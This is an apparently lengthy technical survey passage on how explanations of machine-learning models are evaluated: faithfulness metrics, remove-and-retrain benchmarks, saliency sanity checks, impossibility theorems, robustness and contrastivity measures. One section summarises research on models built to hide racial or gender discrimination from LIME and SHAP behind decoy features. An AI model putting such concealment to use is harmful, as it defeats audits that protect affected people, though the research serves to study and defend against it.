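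A weaker reading treats an attribution as only a ranking of features. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) scores an explainer by how often changing its top-ranked feature moves the prediction more than changing its bottom-ranked one. The Shapley values pass this test on this loan, since resetting D moves the score by 0.10 and resetting A moves it by 0.05. However, the test does not reset M, which would move the score more than either.

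### One requirement with three open choices

Shanklin and colleagues argue that every metric of this kind combines three choices:

- the *comparisons*, meaning which altered inputs to try;
- the *assessment*, meaning what counts as a good response from the model to each one;
- the *aggregation*, meaning how to turn the results into a single number.

In symbols, the faithfulness of an explanation e is

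F(e) = 𝒜 [ ℓ(x, x′) ], with x′ drawn from ν

where ν supplies the altered inputs x′, ℓ assesses the model's scores on x and x′, and 𝒜 aggregates. Either ν or ℓ must depend on the explanation. For comprehensiveness, ν supplies just one input, the case without the named features, ℓ is the fall in the score, and there is nothing to average. Infidelity uses many altered inputs, assesses each by the squared error of the attribution's prediction, and takes the mean.

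They rewrote eight published metrics in this form, and each version ranks explanations exactly as the original does. They also proved that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can reverse each other's rankings. In their example, a model with four features gives the case a score of 20. Of three attributions, the one with a perfect infidelity score ranks last on both sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Adding a feature never lowers the model's score, so the model isn't contrived to behave oddly.

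They explain the disagreement by saying that faithfulness is one requirement that people have not fully specified. Faithfulness is a kind of accuracy, and only a definite claim can be accurate. "Debt ratio" is not definite, because it could mean that the score depends on debt or that debt is enough to support the score. An attribution is even less definite, because a reader can take its numbers as predictions, as an order of importance or as a way of picking out the top few features.

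If they are right, an evaluator should choose a metric by asking what the reader will use the explanation for. The doctor looking for false alarms wants to know whether the sepsis alert would have fired without the high lactate reading, which calls for comprehensiveness, with a normal lactate level as the reference. The lawyer's expert has to account for the whole rise from 6% to 32%, so it matters more that the numbers add up to that rise. The use won't always settle every choice, and some stayed open when Shanklin and colleagues worked through the notices that US lenders send to rejected applicants.

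### Noisy measures or a contested idea?

A simpler explanation is that the metrics are noisy measures of the same thing. Some evidence supports this. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites tests by Tomsett and colleagues in which popular faithfulness metrics agreed only weakly, and some depended heavily on settings their inventors had not documented. If noise were the whole problem, evaluators could average several metrics.

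The loan model counts against that, because its eight scores are exact and the calculation involves no sampling, yet comprehensiveness and sufficiency still favour different reasons. Both results are correct, but for different questions, so averaging them would only obscure the difference. Noise does add to the disagreement in real tests, where evaluators have to approximate and the method of removing features can distort the result. Shanklin and colleagues accept that some choices, such as what to replace a removed feature with, could count as measurement error in one setting and as part of the question in another.

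A more serious rival view is that people disagree about what faithfulness is. One person may call an explanation faithful only if the model's internal calculation uses the reasons the explanation gives, while another may only require that removing those reasons lowers the model's score. Shanklin and colleagues reply that all eight metrics share one standard, because each checks a claim against the model's scores. But they included only metrics that rely solely on those scores, so the agreement partly reflects how they chose the metrics.

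Suppose the first lender calculates the eight loan scores from a formula, and a second stores the same scores in a lookup table. Every metric above gives any explanation the same result for both models. Jacovi and Goldberg define faithfulness as accuracy about a model's reasoning, so they could say that an explanation describes one model accurately but not the other. The claim that faithfulness is one unfinished requirement is therefore convincing for tests of inputs and outputs, the scope Shanklin and colleagues set themselves, but it doesn't settle whether such tests are enough.

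### Inputs the model has never seen

All eight rows of the loan table describe people who might really apply, so the model's score for each row is meaningful. With real data, removing a feature can create an unrealistic input. Replacing a 22-year-old's short account history with a typical one could produce an applicant who opened an account at the age of five. In an image, removal usually means painting pixels grey or black, and few training photographs contain such patches. The model's score on such an input may fall because the removed feature mattered or because the input is unlike the training data.

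Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) showed how large this effect can be in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, correctly classified 76.68% of intact images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with an average colour, accuracy fell to 0.5%. They then trained new models on images damaged in the same way, and these reached 63.53%. Most of the useful information had survived the damage, but the original model couldn't use it. In a deletion test without retraining, even a random heatmap would seem to mark the pixels that mattered.

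The distortion can also favour one prediction over others. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) shows that masking unimportant parts of a medical scan pushes a model towards "healthy" even when the tumour stays visible. A deletion test would count that fall in the tumour score as evidence that the masked parts mattered. SHAP and LIME also run the model on altered copies of the case, so an explainer and the metric used to evaluate it can agree because they share the same error.

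Evaluators can try to choose a better filler for the removed parts of an image. According to *Back to the Baseline* (2025), a good filler removes the information without making the image unfamiliar, and an image made only of filler should get nearly equal scores for every class. These aims conflict in practice because a filler made from the image, such as a blurred copy, looks more natural but keeps some of the information.

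For tabular data, *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues, 2026) replaces removed features with values resampled from the training data to fit the rest of the case. This avoids unrealistic cases, such as a five-year-old with a bank account. But if income and debt are closely related, an income value chosen to fit the debt will restore much of the information the evaluator tried to remove. The test then measures how much information a feature adds to the others, rather than how much the model uses it.

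Evaluators should at least report how unusual their altered inputs are. *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes* (2024) notes that tests which flip, insert or delete features don't check whether the resulting inputs resemble the model's training data.

### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues turned their retraining experiment into a benchmark called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". For every image in the training and test sets, an explainer ranks the pixels by importance, and the evaluator replaces the top 10%, 30% or more with the average colour. The evaluator then trains five new models from scratch on the altered images for each setting. The better the explainer, the more accuracy the new models should lose.

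They first checked the idea on artificial data with 16 features, only four of which carried any information. They ranked the features in the worst possible order, with the 12 useless ones at the top. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as they removed features, as though the ranking were good, but with retraining it stayed level until they had removed all 12 useless features.

On three large image collections, the basic explainers tested did no better than choosing pixels at random. These were gradients (how much the score responds to a tiny change in each pixel), integrated gradients (which add up such responses along a path from a blank image) and guided backpropagation (a variant that discards negative signals). Two methods that average or compare many noisy copies of a heatmap did far better.

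Retraining solves one problem but creates another, because the retrained models are not the model that the explainer described. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original model too. *GANMEX* (2020) treats ROAR more as a test of whether an explainer finds the dataset's key features.

The difference matters when features overlap. Suppose the lender's data also included monthly repayments, which nearly duplicate the debt ratio, and the model used only the debt ratio. An explanation naming the debt ratio would be correct. But after the debt ratio was removed, a retrained model would use repayments instead and lose almost no accuracy, so ROAR would give the explanation a low score. Hooker and colleagues say that testing at several levels of removal can reveal such duplicates, because accuracy drops sharply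 once the last duplicate is removed. The drop shows that the data contains duplicates, but not which of them the original model used.

Removing pixels can also reveal the answer. If an explainer outlines a bird precisely and the evaluator paints it grey, a retrained model can recognise the bird from the shape of the grey area. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) credits this finding to the creators of ROAD, a successor to ROAR. ROAD fills each gap with noisy estimates based on the surrounding pixels and does not retrain the model. *Smaller is Better* (2025) prefers this method because it avoids both unfamiliar inputs and the computation needed for retraining.

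Both benchmarks have a weakness that is easy to exploit. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) blurred heatmaps before testing them. Blurring uses only the heatmap, so it can't add any information about the model. Yet it improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD result in 78 of 81. Some of the gains were small, and the results for Grad-CAM heatmaps were inconclusive.

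The likely reason is the shape of the removed area. On a collection of bird photographs, retrained models were 71% accurate after a random half of the pixels was removed, but only 28% accurate after one random rectangle of the same area was removed. A bird is still easy to recognize through scattered gaps, but one large gap can hide it completely. Removing pixels according to a blurred heatmap takes them out in larger clumps, which gives the heatmap some of the same advantage.

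Song and colleagues also give a small example in which the worse explanation gets the better ROAR score. The input has two bits, and the correct answer is always the first. One explainer reports whichever bit the model uses, while another always reports the first bit. Removing the first bit from every input always removes the answer, so the second explainer scores better even though its output contains no information about the model.

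*Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) reports another inconsistency. Under ROAR and most tests without retraining, an explainer can do well when the evaluator removes the most important features first and badly when the evaluator removes the least important first. This may be less of a defect than it seems, because it reflects the known disagreement between comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Removing the most important features first tests whether the model depends on them, and removing the least important first tests whether the important ones are enough.

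### Heatmaps that ignore the model

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) changed the model instead of removing features. An explanation of a trained model should look different once the training is undone, so they replaced a model's learned values with random ones, layer by layer from the output end, and compared the heatmaps before and after. In a second test, they trained a model on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, then compared its heatmaps with those of a model trained on the correct labels.

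Plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed in both tests, as they should. Guided backpropagation and a version of Grad-CAM combined with it produced nearly the same heatmaps no matter how much of the model the researchers scrambled. These heatmaps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without using the model.

Integrated gradients fell in between. After the researchers scrambled several parts of the model, the heatmap still showed the outline of a bird, but it no longer matched the original in which pixels counted for or against the answer. A radiologist glancing at such a heatmap could easily take it for a real explanation.

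*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) replied that the result depends on the images. If a picture contains one object on a plain background, a heatmap has little else to highlight, whatever the model has learned. The paper instead used images containing two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one model to name the digit and another the shape. Guided backpropagation passed the test on these images because it highlighted the object that each model had learned to name.

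Both results can be true because guided backpropagation responds to the model on some tasks and barely responds on others, so a hospital would need to run the check on its own scans. Passing the check proves little, since a heatmap can change completely and still be wrong. The chest X-ray heatmaps that Chapagai and colleagues studied passed a similar check but were almost no help in catching mistakes.

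### What attributions cannot show

Better metrics cannot remove every limit, because even a perfectly calculated attribution cannot answer some questions. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* for methods with two properties. *Completeness* means that the numbers assigned to the features add up to the difference between the model's output for the case and its average output for the reference cases. *Linearity* means that when a model adds up a separate score for each feature, each feature gets the number it would get if the model used only that feature. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

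The idea behind the proof is easiest to see with one feature. Suppose a model uses only income, and an applicant earning $30,000 has a denial score of 0.60 when the average is 0.40. Completeness fixes the number for income at 0.20, the difference between the two. The applicant wants to know whether earning slightly more would help. Two models could both give this applicant 0.60, but just above $30,000 the score might fall in one and rise in the other. Both could still average 0.40, because the average also depends on their scores for people with very different incomes. The explanation is 0.20 for both models, so the applicant can't tell from it which one the lender is using.

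The theorem extends this to many features. For any two ways in which a model might behave close to the case, there are two models that behave in those ways and get the same number for the feature in question. Anyone who has to tell them apart from the attribution is therefore guessing, in the sense that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity is the chance of detecting a behaviour when it is present, and specificity is the chance of correctly ruling it out when it is absent. A coin toss gets 0.5 on both, which is as good as the formula allows. The result applies to numerical features and to models flexible enough to fit any line with a few bends, which includes most neural networks. It does not apply to linear models, or directly to the loan table, where each feature has only two values.

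A worst-case theorem might matter little in practice if trained models rarely come near the worst case. Bilodeau and colleagues checked this on five tabular and three image datasets, training ten networks on each. They tested how well explanation methods could predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to guessing in nearly every test. Gradients and LIME, which focus on inputs close to the one being explained, sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

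Their alternative is to test the model directly. An evaluator can make many small changes to a feature and record the scores to find out whether such changes matter. For a model whose output changes no faster than its inputs, they calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect an effect of one percentage point from 5% changes to ten features, with over 90% sensitivity and no false alarms. By the same formula, a single feature needs only five runs. A lender could easily do that for an applicant who asks about income, but the applicant can't do it alone because they have no access to the model.

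Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, call an explanation informative if it rules out some of the ways the model might treat other cases. SHAP values are uninformative about decision trees of unlimited depth, because a deep enough tree can produce the same values while treating any finite set of other cases in any way. They become informative if the reader knows a limit on the tree's depth. Gradients become informative if the reader knows that the model's slope is limited and cannot change too abruptly.

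This makes the limits look less severe than Bilodeau and colleagues' title suggests. It also suggests a practical requirement for a standard, that an attribution should come with evidence of how simple or stable the model is near the case being explained. SHAP values for a shallow tree can support conclusions that the same values for an unrestricted model can't.

Another limit is that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once, which *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) establishes with a computer-checked proof. Suppose a lender retrains its model every month on data that includes two strongly correlated features, debt ratio and monthly repayments. One month's model may rely on debt ratio and the next on repayments, with equal accuracy. A faithful ranking would have to change between those months, so a fixed ranking would be wrong about one of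 the models. Ranking the two features as tied keeps the explanation stable, but the borrower can no longer learn from it which one the model used.

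## Measuring robustness

An explanation can change when someone retrains the model, reruns the explainer, alters the case slightly or switches to another explainer. Researchers use "robustness" and "stability" for resistance to any of these changes, so a vendor's promise of robust explanations means little until the vendor specifies which changes it tested.

| What changes | What stays the same | Measures |
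|---|---|---|
| the explainer's random samples | case, model and explainer | Variables Stability Index |
| the case, slightly | model and explainer | local Lipschitz ratio, maximum sensitivity |
| the model, through retraining | data and explainer | top-k overlap, flip rate |
| the explainer | case and model | feature agreement, rank agreement |

An explainer can pass one of these tests and fail another. Exact SHAP values are computed without random sampling, so repeated runs give the same values for one applicant, but a nearly identical applicant may still get a different main reason.

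### Running the same explainer twice

Like LIME, the usual approximations of SHAP rely on random samples, so a second run can give different reasons. Visani, Bagli and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical stability indices for LIME*, measure this by running LIME several times and comparing every pair of runs. If each run names p features, and F and F′ are the sets that two runs name, then

VSI = average of |F ∩ F′| / p over all pairs of runs

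A value of 1 means every run selected the same features. A companion index measures how well the weights agree by counting how often their 95% confidence intervals overlap.

Visani and colleagues tried both indices on a credit model trained on records from several Italian lenders, running LIME ten times on one reliable payer. The runs agreed when the settings were suitable, but badly chosen settings produced a different explanation each time. The check took about ten seconds on a laptop, so a lender has little reason to skip it. But they warn that LIME can give the same explanation every time and still describe the model badly.

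*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) ran a sampling version of SHAP five times per case. On Give Me Some Credit, a public loan dataset, two runs on the same borrower ranked different features first in 42.9% of comparisons. Another sampling method reduced this to 32.0%. On two other datasets, the usual leading feature came first in 96–97% of runs, so a good result on one dataset doesn't guarantee a good result on another.

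A lender can make every rerun identical by storing the random seed, the number that starts the sampling. This lets an expert reproduce the explanation later, but it only preserves one of several possible explanations. Drawing more samples, or calculating SHAP exactly where the model allows it, reduces how much the explanation varies between seeds.

### Explaining two similar cases

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, compare the change in an explanation with the change in the case. Their *local Lipschitz ratio* is

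L(x) = max ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖, over every x′ within a distance ε of x

where φ(x) is the attribution for case x and ‖·‖ is straight-line distance. An evaluator has to search for the worst neighbour and may miss it, so the true ratio can be higher than the reported one. For yes-or-no data, where tiny changes make no sense, they compare each case only with real cases nearby.

*Maximum sensitivity*, from Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, leaves out the division:

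S(x) = max ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖, over every x′ within a distance r of x

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes maximum sensitivity as a standard measure of robustness. It stays finite as long as the attributions do, whereas the ratio of the change in the explanation to the change in the input can grow without limit if the explanation jumps between two almost identical cases.

To see what these numbers don't measure, suppose the lender replaces its three yes-or-no features with measurements on a scale from 0 to 1. The second and third applicants below are each 0.05 away from the first, and all three have a denial score of 0.80.

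| Applicant | Debt (D) | Missed payments (M) | Short history (A) | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| first | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.08 | D |
| second | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.09 | M |
| third | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.07 | D |

The first two attributions are √(0.06² + 0.05² + 0.01²) = 0.079 apart. Dividing by 0.05 gives a ratio of about 1.6. The main reason has changed from debt to missed payments, even though this ratio looks modest. The third applicant's attribution is exactly as far from the first, so the ratio is again about 1.6, but the main reason is still debt.

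There is also no fixed scale for judging a ratio of 1.6. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola say that no single value is ideal and use the ratio only to compare explainers. The ratio also depends on the units of the inputs. If the first two applicants differed only in debt ratio, and the lender recorded it as a percentage instead of a fraction, the distance between them would be 5 and the robustness ratio would fall from 1.6 to 0.016.

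### Matching the measure to what the user sees

A borrower who receives only the leading reasons never sees the distance between two lists of numbers. For this reader, an evaluator can compare the top k features, T and T′, of two explanations:

- *feature agreement* is |T ∩ T′| / k, the share of the top k features that both explanations name;
- *rank agreement* is the share of the top k places that hold the same feature in both;
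- *Jaccard overlap* is |T ∩ T′| / |T ∪ T′|, the number of shared features divided by the number that appear in either list.

For the first two applicants, feature agreement is 0 when k is 1 and 1 when k is 2, while rank agreement is 0 in both cases. The explanation has changed completely if the lender gives one reason, but not at all if it gives two in no particular order. An evaluator should therefore set k to the number of reasons the user sees, and count their order only if the user sees an order. An expert who has to account for the whole score needs the numbers, so distance is a better measure in that case.

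The choice of measure also matters on real data. In the repeated SHAP runs on Give Me Some Credit, the distance between runs exceeded the paper's baseline in about 0% of comparisons, but overlap among the top three features was worse than its baseline in 10–65%, depending on the set-up. However, overlap can exaggerate a small change because a swap between two nearly tied features counts as much as a large reversal. Reporting such features as tied would avoid this.

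### Stable explanations that tell the user nothing

A lender that gave every applicant the same explanation, such as "debt 0.4, missed payments 0.2, short history 0.1", would get a perfect score on every measure described so far. Yeh and colleagues point out that a constant explanation always minimises sensitivity, even when it is nonsense. A robustness score is therefore meaningful only alongside a test of faithfulness.

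A poor robustness score can also be misleading, because some models treat similar cases differently. Suppose a model ignores debt below 40% of income and penalises it heavily above that. Applicants at 39.9% and 40.1% should get different explanations, and an explainer that gave them the same one would be wrong about at least one of them. Restricting the test to pairs that receive the same score from the model helps, but two applicants can reach the same score for different reasons. The evaluator can check for this by resetting each applicant's debt and missed payments and observing how the model responds. If the responses differ in the same way as the explanations, the explanations reflect a real difference in the model's behaviour.

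Whether an explanation should show a model's erratic reactions depends on the user's purpose. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola argue that a developer looking for faults needs to see them, while someone trying to learn about the underlying subject needs the reasons that hold across similar cases.

Averaging the explanations of many slightly altered copies of a case makes the result more stable, and Yeh and colleagues found that it can also improve faithfulness. For a model that reads handwritten digits, averaging lowered the maximum sensitivity of gradient explanations from 0.86 to 0.23 and their infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84. But the average reflects the model's behaviour across similar cases, which may differ from its behaviour on the case being explained. For the applicant at 40.1%, averaging would mix the model's behaviour on both sides of the threshold and understate the role of debt.

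### Retraining the model

A lender that updates its model can measure how often the main reasons for its decisions stay the same. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) compared SHAP's overall feature rankings across 190 pairs of retrained models. Over all 47 features, a linear model had the most stable ranking, with a rank correlation of 0.917 (1 means identical order), compared with 0.76–0.79 for two kinds of tree-based model. But the tree-based models were the most stable on the top five features, with Jaccard overlaps of 0.80 and 0.76. Their lower correlation came mostly from features with almost no influence, which swapped places at random. A neural network's top-five overlap was only 0.38, or about two or three shared features out of five.

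The *flip rate* of two features is the share of model pairs that rank them in opposite orders. *The Attribution Impossibility* reports an experiment with 50 models trained on the same data with different random seeds. The order was unstable for 23% of feature pairs. The worst pair had a flip rate of 0.51, which means that about half the models ranked one feature higher and the rest ranked the other higher.

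*The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) compared models of nearly equal quality and found that changing a network's starting weights generally altered the explanations more than shuffling its training data did. Combining explanations from many models can produce a steadier ranking, but it doesn't explain why the one model that scored a borrower's application rejected it.

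### Explainers that disagree about the same case

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, asked 25 data scientists what they counted as disagreement between explainers. Of these, 24 said that the numbers from different explainers were not directly comparable, and 21 said the top features were the most critical information. The researchers based two measures, feature agreement and rank agreement, on these interviews. They also defined stricter versions that require both explainers to agree on whether a feature raised or lowered the score.

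To compare the order of a chosen set of n features, they used Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

where d is the difference between a feature's two ranks. It runs from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. Applied to the first two loan applicants, it gives 0.5. A simpler alternative counts the pairs of features that both explanations put in the same order, which here is two out of three.

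They then ran six explainers on tables, news text and images. For the news text, rank agreement was mostly below 0.1. On COMPAS, a set of records about US defendants and their predicted risk of reoffending, 10 of the 15 pairs of explainers gave negatively correlated rankings for several defendants. Feature agreement looked better there, but COMPAS has only seven features. Any two lists of five features must share at least three, so the score can't fall below 0.6, and random lists would average 0.71.

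Agreement between explainers also depended on what counted as a feature. LIME and SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 on images divided into large regions, but the correlation was 0.001 when two gradient-based explainers ranked single pixels.

Krishna and colleagues also asked practitioners how they handled disagreement between explanations in their work. Of the 14 who had encountered it, seven relied on personal rules, such as choosing a favourite explainer, five had no clear method, and only two proposed measuring faithfulness. When participants had to choose between conflicting explanations in the study, about a third of the reasons they gave were that one matched their intuition better, which is a judgement of plausibility.

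SHAP and LIME calculate different things, so they can disagree without either being wrong. Two explainers can also share a mistake, so agreement doesn't prove that they are right. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) trains models so that their explainers agree more. This may make the models easier to explain, but it cannot show which explanation of an existing model to believe.

### Models built to fool explainers

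The tests so far assume that the model's maker is not trying to hide anything. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built models that discriminated by race or gender but whose explanations pointed to harmless features. LIME and SHAP explanations are based on how a model responds to artificial cases, which may not show how it treats real people.

In the simplest version of the attack on COMPAS, a meaningless feature replaced race as the top feature in LIME's explanation for every defendant tested. SHAP was harder to fool, but race was still not the top feature in 84% of cases. The disguised models also had to keep discriminating on real cases. Those built to fool LIME made the same decisions as the openly biased originals in every case, while those built to fool SHAP matched them in 75–91% of cases.

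A robustness test does little to detect this kind of deception, because an explanation that names the same decoy feature for everyone is very stable. Comparing explainers may help, since the models built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP. Researchers are still working on defences, including *SHLIME* (2025), so an auditor who suspects discrimination should also examine the model's decisions on real records.

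### A comparison on healthcare data

Qureshi, Noor and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability in action*, applied LIME, SHAP and Anchors to a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, on four public healthcare datasets. Anchors explains a prediction with an if-then rule. They added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each patient's data and measured the total change in the attribution:

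R = average of ‖φ(x) − φ(x + noise)‖₁ over all patients

where ‖·‖₁ means adding up the absolute changes. For Anchors, they used 1 minus the Jaccard overlap between the features in the two rules. Lower is more stable in both cases. Agreement between LIME and SHAP is the average rank correlation for the top two, three, four and five features.

| Dataset | Records | LIME–SHAP agreement | LIME change | SHAP change | Anchors change |
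|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caesarean sections | 26,284 | 0.46 | 0.0477 | 0.0002 | 0.39 |
| Diabetic retinopathy | 1,151 | 0.08 | 0.0428 | 0.0132 | 0.54 |
| Breast cancer | 569 | 0.16 | 0.0422 | 0.0078 | 0.72 |
| Early diabetes | 520 | 0.66 | 0.0672 | 0.0002 | 0.33 |

The Anchors figures are for its least strict setting. SHAP was more stable than LIME on every dataset. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) also found SHAP's rankings more stable on other tables, using a different measure. But the sizes of the gaps are hard to interpret, because LIME and SHAP numbers have different meanings and because LIME's figure also includes variation between runs unless the evaluator fixes its random samples. Rerunning LIME without any noise would separate that variation from the effect of the noise.

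SHAP's explanations may have changed so little on the caesarean and early diabetes data largely because of the test itself. Many entries in these datasets are codes, such as 0 for "no" and 1 for "yes". A decision tree typically splits such a feature halfway between the codes, so noise of 0.01 almost never changes the result. Qureshi and colleagues warn that the noise ignores valid categories and medical ranges, and that their scores do not show stability under realistic changes in a patient.

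For one patient in the early diabetes data, noise changed the LIME explanation substantially even though the prediction stayed the same. In a similar example for Anchors, one rule requires an age of at most 47.5 and the other an age above 58. Such small noise could not move a patient from one group to the other, so the example probably contains an error, which is a reason for some caution about the Anchors results.

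The study also tested TabNet, a neural network that shows which features it used. On the breast cancer data, its explanations changed by 0.0000, the best result of all, but the model was right only 43% of the time.

### Who is harmed by unstable explanations

Suppose two patients on the same ward have nearly identical readings and both trigger a sepsis alert. One alert lists lactate first among its reasons and the other lists heart rate first, only because the explainer drew different samples. A doctor with a minute for each patient might recheck the lactate test for the first and miss the same laboratory error in the second. A robustness test for this doctor should change the readings by realistic amounts and compare the reasons that fit on the screen.

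People challenging a decision base their arguments on the stated reason. Two defendants with almost the same record and risk score might receive different explanations, one leading with age, which the defendant cannot dispute, and the other with past offences, which a lawyer can check for errors. If the difference comes from the explainer, the first defendant may never discover a mistake in the record. Similarly, a rejected borrower might spend a year paying off debt, only to learn that the main reason given is now missed payments.

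Auditors are more affected by changes between models. If two correlated features swap places in the ranking after an update, an auditor may wrongly conclude that the model now treats patients differently. Measuring beforehand how much rankings vary across several retrained models would show the auditor how large a change to expect by chance.

One response is to pass cases with poor explanations to a person. In *Knowing What You Cannot Explain*, Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues (2025) trained a filter to do this when an explanation seems unfaithful, unstable or implausible. On five datasets with simulated judgements of quality, the filter's scores for separating good explanations from bad ones ranged from 0.67 to 0.99, where 0.5 is chance. These results are partly circular, because the filter received the same faithfulness and stability scores that helped to define a bad explanation. The filter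 also withholds the prediction, which could be dangerous in sepsis cases. A hospital would probably do better to show the alert without reasons.

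## Measuring contrastivity

A doctor who expected heart failure but sees "pneumonia" on the screen wants to know why the model chose pneumonia over heart failure. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) reviewed research from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science and concluded that people ask why one thing happened rather than another, even when they only say "why?". Miller calls the outcome that happened the *fact* and the alternative the person had in mind the *foil*, terms borrowed from the philosopher Peter Lipton.

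An explanation can be good for one foil and bad for another. In Miller's example, Elizabeth opens a door because she is hot. That explains why she didn't leave the door closed, but not why she opened it instead of turning on the air conditioning, since being hot is a reason to do either. A contrastive explanation leaves out the reasons that fact and foil share, so it is usually shorter than a full account. Someone given two complete explanations, one for each outcome, has to find the difference themselves.

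Some philosophers reject the claim that every explanation is contrastive. Van Bouwel and Weber, whom Miller discusses, think that people sometimes ask out of curiosity and want the whole chain of causes. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) cites Ruben, who doubts that causal explanations must be contrastive and thinks older theories could account for contrasts anyway. A standard for AI explanations requires only the weaker claim that people ask for a contrast when an output surprises them, which nobody in this dispute denies.

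Researchers use "contrastivity" for three different measurements:

- how much the explanations for two outcomes differ;
- how far each feature favours the outcome over a named foil;
- whether a counterfactual explanation works, meaning that the suggested change produces the foil and is small and realistic.

### One patient and two diagnoses

Suppose a patient has breathlessness, a fever, swollen ankles and crackling sounds in the lungs. A model scores several diagnoses and chooses the one with the highest score. Each score starts at zero and is the sum of its attributions.

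| Feature | Pneumonia | Heart failure | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fever | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.7 |
| Crackles | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Ankle swelling | −0.1 | 0.5 | −0.6 |
| Total score | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

One way to compare the two attributions is their cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions:

cos(φ, φ′) = Σ φᵢφ′ᵢ / (‖φ‖ ‖φ′‖) = −0.06 / 0.365 ≈ −0.16

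The explanations are clearly different, but the doctor can't use the −0.16. She needs the last column of the table, which shows that fever favours pneumonia and ankle swelling favours heart failure. Crackles don't help answer "why pneumonia rather than heart failure?" because they support both equally. With SHAP or integrated gradients, subtracting one attribution from the other gives the attribution for the difference between the two scores.

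The cosine also misses a serious error. If the explainer swapped the two lists and gave the heart failure numbers for pneumonia, the cosine would still be −0.16.

### When explanations should differ

Tests of whether explanations differ between classes are most common for heatmaps. *On the Properties of Feature Attribution for Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2026) compares the heatmap for the class being explained with the heatmap for another class picked at random, using a standard measure of image similarity. *CASE* (Williamson, Ji and Dwyer, 2025) compares the heatmaps for the model's first and second choices for each photograph, measuring how much their brightest 5% of pixels overlap. An explainer passed if its median overlap was significantly below 50%, a lenient threshold. On ImageNet photographs, Grad-CAM failed for three of four image classifiers. It passed for the fourth, but failed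 when the researchers took the heatmap from a different layer.

A failure may not be the explainer's fault. If a model's top two guesses are both breeds of dog, it may look at the same parts of the photograph for both, and then nearly identical heatmaps would be accurate. Khakzar, Khorsandi and colleagues (2022), in *Do Explanations Explain?*, avoided this problem by building images for which they knew the right answer. On a background of noise they placed two patches, one generated to raise the score for class a and the other for class b, each with as little effect as possible on the other class. Where S_a and S_b are the two heatmaps, their score is

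Σ min(S_a, S_b) over both patches / (Σ S_a over patch a + Σ S_b over patch b)

The score is 0 if the colour moves completely from one patch to the other and 1 if the two heatmaps are identical. FullGrad, which combines gradients from every layer, scored 0.93, and a fast version of SHAP scored 0.51. Grad-CAM did much better at 0.18, and Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the smallest region that preserves the prediction, scored 0.04. But when the image contained only one patch, Extremal Perturbation tended to highlight that patch even when explaining a class the patch had no effect on, a mistake that only Grad-CAM reliably avoided.

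Making heatmaps more distinct can also make them less faithful to the score for a single class. Williamson and colleagues designed an explainer that removes the evidence a class shares with the classes the model most often confuses it with. It passed their overlap test on all four classifiers. But on one of them, deleting the pixels it highlighted lowered the model's confidence by 0.132 on average, compared with 0.154 for an older method. In the diagnosis example, crackles add 0.3 to the pneumonia score, so an explanation that omits them would do worse on comprehensiveness, although it would answer the doctor's question better.

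A class-difference score tests only whether explanations of different outputs differ as expected, unless the evaluator knows that the model used different evidence for those outputs, as in the experiment with patches. Because such scores rely on that expectation, Dembinsky and colleagues count them as measures of plausibility.

### Why the score is empty with two outcomes

Many models choose between only two outcomes. In the loan model, the approval score is 1 minus the denial score, so whatever raises one lowers the other by the same amount. The SHAP values for approval are therefore those for denial with the signs reversed. The cosine similarity of the two lists is −1, the best possible result on a test in which lower similarity is better.

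But the score would be −1 for any other numbers too. A lender could replace the SHAP values with random ones, reverse their signs for approval and get the same perfect score. If the metric ignores signs, as a comparison of the most important features often does, the two explanations are identical and get the worst possible score. Either way, the score depends only on how the metric treats signs.

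### Does a larger divergence mean a better explanation?

Mersha, Yigezu and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework with Novel Metrics for Evaluating the Effectiveness of XAI*, score contrastivity with Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one set of shares differs from another:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(i) log [P(i) / Q(i)]

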